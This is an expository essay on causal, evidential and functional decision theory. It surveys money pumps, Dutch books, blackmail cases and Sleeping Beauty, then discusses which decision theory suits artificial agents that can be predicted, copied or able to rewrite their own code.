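In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) traces the problem to an awkward difference in how causalists value present and future acts. A follower of CDT ignores what her present act indicates about the boxes but considers what her future act indicates. Rothfus proposes a version of CDT that removes this difference and satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms, but he also shows that treating present and future acts alike is not always enough to satisfy the principle. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) suggests that the problem is not limited to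 CDT. Under the assumptions about agents' knowledge that make CDT and EDT inconsistent over time, every theory that meets two attractive conditions has a similar problem.

### Paying to switch boxes

Gallow, who defends a version of CDT, describes a case in which causalists lose money over and over. In his Utility Cycle, an agent can take one of three boxes. An 80% accurate predictor has filled them as follows, and each of the two wrong forecasts is equally likely:

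| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose that only A and B are available, and let a be her credence that she will take A. Her credence is then 0.1 + 0.7a that the predictor forecast A, 0.8 − 0.7a that it forecast B, and 0.1 that it mistakenly forecast C. For CDT:

U(A) = −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

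U(B) = 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 = 70a

B is worth $70 more than A whatever she expects to do. By the same reasoning, C is worth $70 more than B when only those two are available, and A is worth $70 more than C.

Now an assistant asks which of the three boxes she wants. When she names A, he says C is no longer available and offers to fetch B instead for $60. She pays, because she values the switch at $70. If she had named B, he would have offered her C for $60, and if she had named C, he would have offered her A. She can know all this in advance and still be unable to avoid paying. She has an 80% chance of losing exactly $60, a 10% chance of gaining $40 and a 10% chance of losing $160, so she loses $60 on average.

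She will also pay $60 just to change the order in which someone offers her the boxes. Suppose she can first take or refuse A, and if she refuses, she chooses between B and C. She knows she would then choose C, so she takes A. If she can instead take or refuse B first, she knows that after refusing she would choose A over C, so she takes B. Since B looks worth $70 more than A, she pays $60 to have B offered first.

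Gallow admits that the usual reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" doesn't work here. Someone who named B and refused to switch would face the same boxes, with the same money in them, and would end up $60 richer than someone who named A and then paid to switch to B.

The case also seems to conflict with the principle that irrelevant options should not affect a choice. In an old joke, a diner prefers steak to chicken until the waiter mentions fish, and then asks for the chicken. Similarly, any box that is permissible to take when all three are available becomes the wrong choice when one of the others is removed. Gallow answers that the third box is relevant. A is better than C and C is better than B, so having C available gives the agent another reason to prefer A to B. This may reconcile the case with the principle, but Gallow accepts that the agent still loses money.

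Gallow advises causalists to accept the loss as a tragedy of the commons among one person's successive selves. Herders who share a pasture can ruin it even if each acts rationally, because none of them can bind the others. Likewise, an agent who cannot bind her later self may lose money through a series of rational choices. The comparison is imperfect because herders compete for grass while her selves all want the same money, but her selves do disagree about the boxes. If she starts out thinking all three forecasts equally likely, she values keeping her first box at $0 and switching at −$60. Once she has named A and expects to switch, she still values switching at −$60 but values keeping A at −$70. This disagreement makes Gallow's reply stronger here than it would be for Two Rooms.

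Gallow raised a simplified version of the case with Schwarz, who pointed out that whether the agent should pay also depends on what the predictor can foresee. An agent who considers the whole sequence in advance will be undecided among the three boxes. If the predictor cannot foresee which box she will name, she should go on thinking that each forecast is equally likely, and she has no reason to pay. If it can foresee this, Schwarz agrees that she should pay to switch. But he finds it worrying that, before she learns which box she has named, she would prefer not to switch, even though she knows she will prefer to switch once she learns, whichever box it is.

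### Choosing a whole plan

All these losses involve an agent who cannot settle her later choices in advance. A causalist might therefore change CDT so that the agent follows the plan she would have committed to at the start, even if nothing forces her to. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. In their two-stage game, the buyer has four plans: opt out on Monday, or stay in and then buy the first box, the second box or neither. Staying in and buying neither always leaves him 20 cents better off than opting out, so policy-CDT never recommends opting out, and the Dutch book fails.

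But he still buys a box on Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction when he forms his plan, so one of the plans that include a purchase looks worth at least $0.50. Policy-CDT saves him from losing $0.20 for certain and has him lose $0.25 on average instead. Similarly, in Two Rooms it recommends entering Room 2 and taking a box, which satisfies the Guaranteed Principle but usually leaves the agent with nothing. The table compares the average results, assuming an almost perfect Frustrater in Two Rooms and, in Newcomb Insurance, the version of CDT that Schwarz favours:

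| | Choosing act by act | Choosing a whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer with an opt-out | −$0.20 | −$0.25 |
| Newcomb Insurance with a coin | $125 | $75 |
| Two Rooms | $35 | about $0 |
| Utility Cycle with an assistant | −$60 | $0 |

The plan leaves her richer only in the Utility Cycle, because there she keeps the box she first names. Policy-CDT prevents an agent from paying to avoid her own later choices, though she may still make choices that are worth paying to avoid.

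It is also unclear when a plan should begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If her plan begins on Thursday, before the scan, she would have committed to one-boxing, so under policy-CDT she should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, and she should take both. A causalist will find it hard to explain why a decision about a peppermint should make this difference. She could start every plan before any prediction, but policy-CDT would then recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem itself.

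*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a way to get an agent to follow the plan that is best in advance by changing her beliefs instead of her decision rule. As in Neal's argument, she gives some credence to being the predictor's simulation, so ordinary CDT may recommend one-boxing.

Another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples has no obvious solution within policy-CDT. Suppose the buyer's wife, not the buyer, answers the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20 to stop him from buying a box on Tuesday. Under policy-CDT, each of them follows a plan for their own choices, but here a different person makes each choice.

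## Whether the rival theories can be exploited too

The exploitation schemes support an acausal theory only if its followers don't lose money in similar ways. EDT tells an agent to decline the Adversarial Offer, so she has no reason to pay to avoid it. But causalists have found other offers that evidentialists accept at a loss.

### Paying not to know

Gallow's richer box always holds $10 more than the poorer one, but EDT values the richer box at 20 and the poorer one at 90. Adapting an example by Ian Wells, Gallow supposes that the game's producers now let Oliver tell the agent what is in the boxes. Once she knows the contents, whatever they are, an agent who follows EDT will take the richer box, so she expects 20 if she listens and 90 if she doesn't. The producers then say that they will take $60 from Oliver if she refuses to listen. She cares only about Oliver, but she still refuses and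 lets them take his $60, because 90 − 60 = 30 is more than 20.

The sums can be much larger. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, lets the agent look inside the opaque box for free before she chooses. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing without looking has an expected value of $900,000 under EDT. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking has an expected value of $101,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. But if the fee is small, she still ends up richer on average than a causalist, who looks and takes both boxes.

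Wells therefore devised a case in which the predictor has no effect on the money. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor who knows the contents forecasts which she will do, then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the bill and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss decides. The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is perfect, the EDT values are:

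| | Light on | Light off | Before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | 3,000 | −3,667 | −2,000 |
| Take it for free | 2,667 | −4,000 | 1,000 |

To the evidentialist, paying for the box looks better by $333 whether the light is on or off. It looks worse beforehand because people who pay for the box see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take it for free see it on three-quarters of the time. The evidentialist foresees that she would waste $3,000 if she looked, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

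An evidentialist can say that she loses only because she can't bind herself to take the box for free. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a single decision in which evidentialists do worse with the same opportunities. The two agents have different beliefs about what they will do after looking, so they do not face the same choice at the start. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that this reply would also undermine the usual argument for one-boxing, since one-boxers and two-boxers have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box.

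Weatherson adds a case without this difference. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down", and then a demon who has forecast her strategy guesses how the coin landed. On heads, every theory recommends "up", which pays $400 if the demon guesses wrong and $40 if it guesses right. On tails, EDT recommends "down", which pays $44, but the demon can then always infer the result from her answer, so she averages $42 overall. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" on tails too. This pays only $34 on average when the coin lands tails, but the demon can no longer infer anything from her answer, so she averages $127 overall. Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the $400 prize were reduced to less than $60, an agent who follows EDT would average more, although the size of that prize has no bearing on the one choice where the theories differ.

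Gallow's complaint about the $60 is also weaker than it looks, because he excuses causalists who repeatedly pay $60 to switch boxes. If an agent may pay to protect herself from her own later choices, the fee alone does not count against EDT. Treating true and relevant information as a threat is harder to excuse.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius tried to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and the agent must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose.

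If she hears that she will win, EDT values the Yankees bet at 1 and the Red Sox bet at 2. If she hears that she will lose, the values are −2 and −1. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.70

Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain 70 cents a game, and Arntzenius thinks that CDT recommends this.

Ahmed and Price reply in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* that the example is subtly incoherent. As Wells explains it, the argument switches between two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, the evidentialist also expects to do better with the Yankees, and EDT tells her to bet on them. Afterwards, EDT tells her to bet on the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox end up a dollar better off. She doesn't choose the bet she expects to be worse at either time.

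In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares its title with Lewis's paper, Schwarz objects that this reply assumes EDT, because the reply judges a bet by its expected return given the agent's evidence at that moment, which is the EDT formula. If we instead count winnings over many games, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, people who always bet on the Yankees win more.

But a causalist who can anticipate her own choice would not always bet on the Yankees either. Suppose she hears that she will lose. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win, and under CDT she should switch. If she then expects to bet on the Red Sox, she should switch back. Wells shows that she too would pay a small fee before the season to keep the predictor from speaking, so the case gives causalists little advantage.

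### XOR blackmail

A clearer case against EDT comes from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which credits it to Soares and Fallenstein (2015). An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts how she would respond to a demand for $1,000, and sends the demand only if exactly one of these is true:

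1. She has no termites and will pay.
2. She has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is a programming term for "one or the other but not both".) Once she has the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth −1,000 under EDT and refusing is worth −1,000,000, so she pays. Under CDT and FDT she should refuse, because neither her act nor her decision procedure affects whether the house has termites.

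Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. The average costs of the two policies are:

Pay if the letter comes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

Refuse if it comes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

People who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse, but they receive a letter whenever they don't have termites, and pay $1,000 each time. The forecast determines only who receives a letter, whereas in Newcomb's problem it determines whether the money is there.

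The tickle defence doesn't help, because whether the letter is sent depends on what the agent will actually do, and she can know her own desires without knowing that. An evidentialist can correctly reply that everyone who received the letter and paid was free of termites. But before the letter arrived, the agent would have preferred to be someone who refuses, and the blackmailer profits from her change of mind.

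### Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be one half, and "thirders" think it should be one third.

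Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 at even odds on tails. Each time she wakes, she bets $10 at even odds on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall either way. A halfer who follows CDT regards each bet as fair, but a halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet. She treats accepting it as evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she also accepts on the other day, so she values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

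In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) shows that evidentialists can't always escape such books by being halfers, as it had seemed they could. In his variant, Beauty always wakes twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if it landed "opposite".

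| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's ticket is worth $1 on average, so everyone buys it. Suppose that she then wakes in a white room. The rooms may be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Halfers and thirders should both think these equally likely, so her credence in "opposite" is two-thirds:

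CDT: ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2

EDT: ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

The causalist declines. The evidentialist reasons that if she buys here she also buys in the black room, since the two situations are symmetrical, so she counts the gain twice. She buys whenever she can and is certain to lose $2. The bookie knows no more than she does and makes no predictions. Conitzer traces her mistake to leaving out one possibility, that the rooms were black then grey, in which case buying in the black room would cost her $24. She leaves it out because waking in a white room has ruled it out.

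Such schemes can exploit causalists too. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents one against thirders who follow CDT, so together with Hitchcock's, there are Dutch books against causalists in both camps. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfers, concludes that CDT is the wrong theory to use in the problem. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz replies that a similar scheme is really a Newcomb problem. He argues that causalists lose because the game pairs them with other causalists, and that none of them could have done better by choosing differently alone. An evidentialist cannot give this defence, because she thinks she should take the links between her choices into account.

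### Buying bad news

Memory loss also leads an evidentialist to waste money in a case where nobody is trying to profit from her. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, imagine that kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before any torture, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory between rounds. Each light is 90% reliable, with red indicating tails and green indicating heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red. He knows that he will decide the same way every time he sees red.

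John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture should be 0.9. If he pays, he may have rigged this light himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. His credence if he pays is about 0.867 in a version where the brightness of the light varies between rounds, which avoids a dispute about how to update on such evidence. EDT therefore tells him to pay if he dreads torture enough. Yet the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Payers have a lower credence in torture when they see a red light only because they see more red lights.

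The case requires only John's ordinary confidence that he would do the same thing twice, not an outside predictor. John also isn't protecting himself from a bad decision later, unlike the evidentialist who refuses to look in the opaque box. An evidentialist could reply that a case involving repeated memory erasure is hardly a fair test, but Isaacs and Levinstein say the same problem arises with two people who are sure to make the same choice.

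### When the agent can see the money

EDT and CDT share a weakness in problems where the agent already knows what a predictor did. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Taking both still gives her $1,000 more, and she can already see the contents, so her choice gives her no new evidence about them. Both theories therefore recommend taking both. A good predictor foresees this, so the agent nearly always finds one box empty.

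Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is in a similar position. He is stranded in a desert without money, and a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can tell whether he will keep his word. Once he is safe in town, paying gains him nothing, so he won't pay if he follows either EDT or CDT. The driver foresees this and leaves him to die.

In these two problems, followers of both theories never hand over money that they could have kept, but they would pay in advance to rule out choices that their theories recommend. If the predictor in the transparent-box case is 99% accurate, an agent who is bound to one-box can expect $990,000 and an agent who will take both boxes can expect $11,000, so binding herself is worth up to $979,000. A causalist will pay this only before the forecast, while an evidentialist will still pay it afterward if she hasn't yet seen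 the boxes.

### Choosing the best plan in advance

An agent who follows an updateless theory acts as if she had already bound herself. She follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, where a policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory in 2009, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of it. In Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, the agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone made any predictions.

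Such an agent one-boxes even when she can see the million, and as the hitchhiker she pays the fare. She refuses the blackmailer because that policy costs $990 less on average. She loses nothing by listening to Oliver or looking at Wells's light, because nothing she learns will make her abandon the better plan. In Conitzer's game, a policy of buying tickets in white and black rooms has an expected value in advance of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she buys only Sunday's ticket.

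She is hard to exploit for a general reason. If she can decline every offer, one of her policies is to decline them all, which leaves her with what she had. A policy that is certain to lose money looks worse than this from the start, so she never adopts it. But this protection depends on how good her initial credences are.

### The bomb in the box

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT can tell an agent to do something she knows to be disastrous. In his example, she faces two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs $100. Taking the Left box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is alone in the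 universe and will never face another prediction.

FDT tells her to take Left. If her procedure returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly didn't plant a bomb, and she saves $100. The risk of dying outweighs this saving only if she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But she can see the bomb, so she knows that taking Left will kill her. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* reports MacAskill's more general charge that FDT violates "guaranteed payoffs", the principle that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

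*Defending Functional Decision Theory* accepts the verdict and compares pointing at the bomb to the hitchhiker pointing out that he is already in town. It argues that people who take Left whatever they see save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and that the objection is only about the exception. A commenter there asks whether the simulated agent also saw a note. If not, the real agent can plan to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. That policy saves $100 in nearly every case and never kills her, so FDT would recommend it. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the predictor simulated her response to the note.

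If the predictor did, the defence shows that an agent would do well to bind herself to Left beforehand, and a follower of CDT or EDT could agree. It is a much less convincing reason to burn to death when nothing is forcing her to. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make such verdicts more acceptable by treating them as cooperation with one's past self instead of as decision theory. That description fits the hitchhiker, who has made a promise, better than the woman with the bomb, who has promised nobody anything and whose past self gains nothing from her death.

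Schwarz makes the same objection to FDT's advice about ordinary blackmail. He says that someone who could escape ruin by paying $1 should pay, even if people who would refuse rarely receive such threats, because this person has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

### Choosing to exist

In Procreation, another of Schwarz's cases, followers of FDT always do badly, not just when a predictor errs. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having them.

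*Defending Functional Decision Theory* puts figures on this. Let a life without children be worth 1,000,000, a life with them 100,000, and not existing 0. Suppose that there is a 99% chance that his father chose as he does, and that he exists only if his father had children. For FDT:

Have children: 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000

Do not: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

A follower of CDT whose father followed FDT takes his existence for granted, has no children and enjoys a life worth 1,000,000. The essay replies that he faces a different problem from a son who follows FDT, because only that son reasons as his father did. To make the comparison fair, it supposes that each father used the same theory as his son. Followers of CDT then almost never exist, while followers of FDT nearly always do.

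This answers the charge that FDT does worse on average. But as another commenter points out, the man asking for advice already exists. FDT asks him to give up most of what makes his life good to secure an existence that his choice can't put at risk.

### Comparing the losses

| Theory | Case | Loss | Expected or sure | Who causes it | Predictor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Adversarial Offer | $0.25 | expected | a seller | yes |
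| CDT | Adversarial Offer with an opt-out | $0.20 | sure | a seller | yes |
| EDT | Refusing to hear Oliver | $60 | sure | the producers | yes |
| EDT | XOR blackmail | $1,000 | sure once the letter comes | a blackmailer | yes |
| EDT | Conitzer's Dutch book | $2 | sure | a bookie | no |
| EDT | John's red light | $1 or $2 | sure | self-imposed | no |
| FDT | Bomb | her life, to save $100 | sure once she sees the bomb | self-imposed | yes |
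| FDT | Procreation | 900,000 in utility | sure, given that he exists | self-imposed | no |

*Dutch-Booking CDT* notes that CDT and EDT are both inconsistent over time but that only CDT falls to Demski's scheme. This is not much of an advantage for EDT, because Conitzer's Dutch book guarantees evidentialists a loss too, and does so without a predictor. But it requires someone to erase the victim's memory, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme against CDT requires only a seller who guesses a little better than chance, which a person is more likely to encounter.

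FDT avoids every loss in the table that another agent inflicts. Nobody would make money by staging Bomb either, because people who take Left whatever they see almost always find no bomb there and keep their $100. FDT is harder to defend in Procreation, because every follower who faces that case suffers the full loss, and the loss doesn't depend on a rare error.

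## Choosing a decision theory for an artificial agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem seems implausible when the chooser is human, but much less so when the chooser is a computer program. Anyone with the program's code can run it beforehand, as the seller could in the Adversarial Offer. They can also read the code, or make copies that will face one another. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people often copy software, and that different people may use copies of the same program to act for them. Critics of CDT therefore argue most strongly against it when the agent is artificial.

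Programs are not always easy to predict. A program's choice depends on its inputs, and someone who runs it today may not know what it will read tomorrow. But moderate accuracy is enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know it well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Suppose that they do whatever they expect it to do. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. For EDT:

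V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

V(defect) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating if the programmers are right more than 75% of the time. CDT recommends defecting however accurate they are.

### Programs that read each other

Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe two charitable funds, each run by an AI system with $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2. Fund 1 values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3, and Fund 2 does the same for Town 2. If neither values clean streets in the other town, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma:

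| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40,000 each | Fund 1: 20,000; Fund 2: 50,000 |
| Fund 1 gives to streets | Fund 1: 50,000; Fund 2: 20,000 | 30,000 each |

Suppose each fund's manager submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. A manager can submit a program that gives to climate only if the other program is identical to it. If both managers do this, each fund gets 40,000, and a manager who switches to any other program gets at most 30,000. But if the two programs differ by even one character, neither gives to climate.

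A more robust program gives to climate with 1% probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both managers submit this program, each simulation contains another simulation, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain. The chain ends after about 100 levels on average, and both programs always give to climate. A manager who instead submits a program that always gives to streets can expect only 0.01 × 50,000 + 0.99 × 30,000 = 30,200.

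*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. The theorem says that if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove S, and both FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have checked such proofs by computer.

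DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that none of this requires an acausal theory. One program reads the other and responds to it, which is ordinary causation, so a manager who follows CDT has good reason to submit such a program. However, the managers do all the reasoning about strategy, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this leaves open how a program should reason for itself.

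### Rewriting the code before the prediction

A program may also be able to change its own code. Soares and others have used this possibility to argue against building CDT into artificial agents:

1. A program that follows CDT expects to meet predictors who will examine its code.
2. If it rewrites itself now as a one-boxer, it will cause those predictors to fill the opaque box.
3. So, by CDT's own standard, it should rewrite itself.
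4. A theory that tells its followers to stop following it is a poor choice for an artificial agent.

What the program should become depends on when the predictor gets its code. Suppose that it can rewrite itself at noon on Monday. If a 99% accurate predictor will copy the code on Tuesday and then fill the boxes, becoming a one-boxer raises the program's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. If the predictor copied the code on Sunday and has already filled the boxes, then according to CDT becoming a one-boxer just costs $1,000. The program should therefore become something that checks the date, taking one box if the predictor copied its code after Monday noon and both boxes otherwise. Some researchers call this successor "son-of-CDT". Sunday's predictor can run its copy, watch it rewrite itself, and see what the new version does, so the average winnings are:

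| | Predictor copied the code on Sunday | Predictor copies the code on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Son-of-CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Critics find it absurd that the date matters when both predictors are equally accurate and offer the same boxes. Causalists think the date is crucial because on Monday the program can still affect what Tuesday's predictor does.

The timing matters in the same way for blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that trades shares and a researcher who has its code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that follows CDT pays. The researcher can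 predict this, so he releases the virus. If the program had rewritten itself to refuse such demands before he obtained its code, he would not have released it. Rewriting itself after that would be too late to deter him.

Soares and Fallenstein apply similar reasoning to people who write programs. A programmer who can change her program after someone has copied it should make it defect against the copy, but if she is writing code that will later face a copy of itself, she should make it cooperate. A causalist can accept both pieces of advice, because in the second case her code causes what both copies do. So even someone certain that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice may have good reason not to build it into a machine.

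### What commitments prove

DiGiovanni accepts that a follower of CDT would often commit to one-boxing, but denies that this supports an acausal theory. The commitment is an act with good effects, so CDT recommends it for causal reasons. He compares the self-modification argument to the claim that consequentialism is self-defeating because constantly calculating consequences leads to worse ones. A consequentialist can adopt simple rules because following them has good consequences.

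The theories still disagree when an agent has had no chance to commit. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent who pays is worth:

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

A follower of CDT would commit to paying if she could do so before the prediction. But if she first hears of the game when the predictor asks for her $100, she will refuse, whereas an updateless agent will pay. DiGiovanni thinks that competition would weed out agents who pay in such cases, since they lose money and gain nothing.

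One commenter on his essay replies that a sensible follower of CDT would make a broad commitment early on, covering even games she has not yet heard of. She would then behave much like an updateless agent, and if she did not, she would end up poorer than one. This seems right for a long-lived program, because most of the predictions it faces will come after its commitment. It shows that acting on acausal advice can benefit an agent, which a causalist can accept. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) pits FDT directly against other theories in a simulation. Results of this kind also depend on which opponents the simulation contains and what they can detect about one another.

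DiGiovanni also doubts that Newcomb-like problems are common. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* calls them "the norm", and in related writing Soares argues that people constantly reveal how they make decisions. For example, a job candidate who is going to be bold already has a confident manner, and the interviewer notices. DiGiovanni answers that resolving to be bold makes the candidate more confident, which is an ordinary causal benefit. He applies the tickle defence to other everyday examples. This is a fair objection to the examples about people, but it applies less well to a program whose exact code somebody else is running.

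### The evidentialist's wager

A designer may not know which theory is correct, and neither may the program. MacAskill and his co-authors argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an agent in this position should often act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT much more likely to be true. The argument applies to altruistic agents, who care about good results wherever they occur:

1. An agent who is unsure which theory is correct should consider how much is at stake according to each theory, as well as how likely each is to be true.
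2. Many other agents face similar choices, and her choice is evidence of what they will do.
3. According to EDT, the results of their choices therefore count when she evaluates her own, so the stakes grow with the number of such agents.
4. According to CDT, she does not influence their choices, so the stakes stay the same.
5. Therefore, if there are enough such agents, she should do what EDT recommends.

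Suppose a famine-relief program can take a sealed container alone, or take it together with an open one that holds 5 tonnes of food. An 80% accurate predictor put 10 tonnes in the sealed container if it forecast that the program would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Under EDT, taking only the sealed container has an expected value of 8 tonnes, and taking both has an expected value of 7. Under CDT, taking both is better by 5 tonnes. If the program has a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT, and multiplies each theory's difference in value by its credence in that theory, the case for taking both has a weight of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the case for taking only the sealed container has a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

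Now add N other relief programs, each with its own predictor and containers. Suppose that the first program's credence that any one of them takes a single container is 0.1 higher if it does so itself. For EDT, each program that takes one container can expect an extra tonne, so the stakes are 1 + 0.1N tonnes:

| Other programs | Stakes for EDT | Weight for one container | Weight for both |
|---|---|---|---|
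| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 440 | 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 10.1 | 4.5 |

The program should take one container if there are more than 440 other programs. If the others are exact copies, the difference in credence is close to 1 rather than 0.1, so about 45 of them are enough.

The calculation treats a tonne at stake according to EDT as equal to a tonne at stake according to CDT. This is easier to defend here than for rival moral theories, because EDT and CDT can assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use. Still, the theories could be rescaled so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size for each. The number of other programs would then make no difference, and the program would follow CDT because it considers CDT more likely to be correct. But a case with one tonne at stake would then count as much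 as a case with a million. Nozick came to think that people respond to the stakes, since many two-boxers would leave the transparent box behind if it held only a dollar.

An infinite universe creates a harder problem. If infinitely many relief programs choose as this one does, the total amount of food may be infinite whichever option it takes, and subtracting one infinite total from another gives no definite answer. The program could instead compare the average amount of food per program. The options would then differ under EDT, but the 5 tonnes at stake under CDT would not change an average over infinitely many programs. Even a tiny credence in EDT would settle the choice, which is suspiciously easy. A causalist could propose a different rule, on which one option is better if it does more good somewhere and no less good anywhere else. With the other programs' choices held fixed, that rule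 favours taking both containers. The wager therefore needs a theory of infinite value, and the choice of theory may decide the result.

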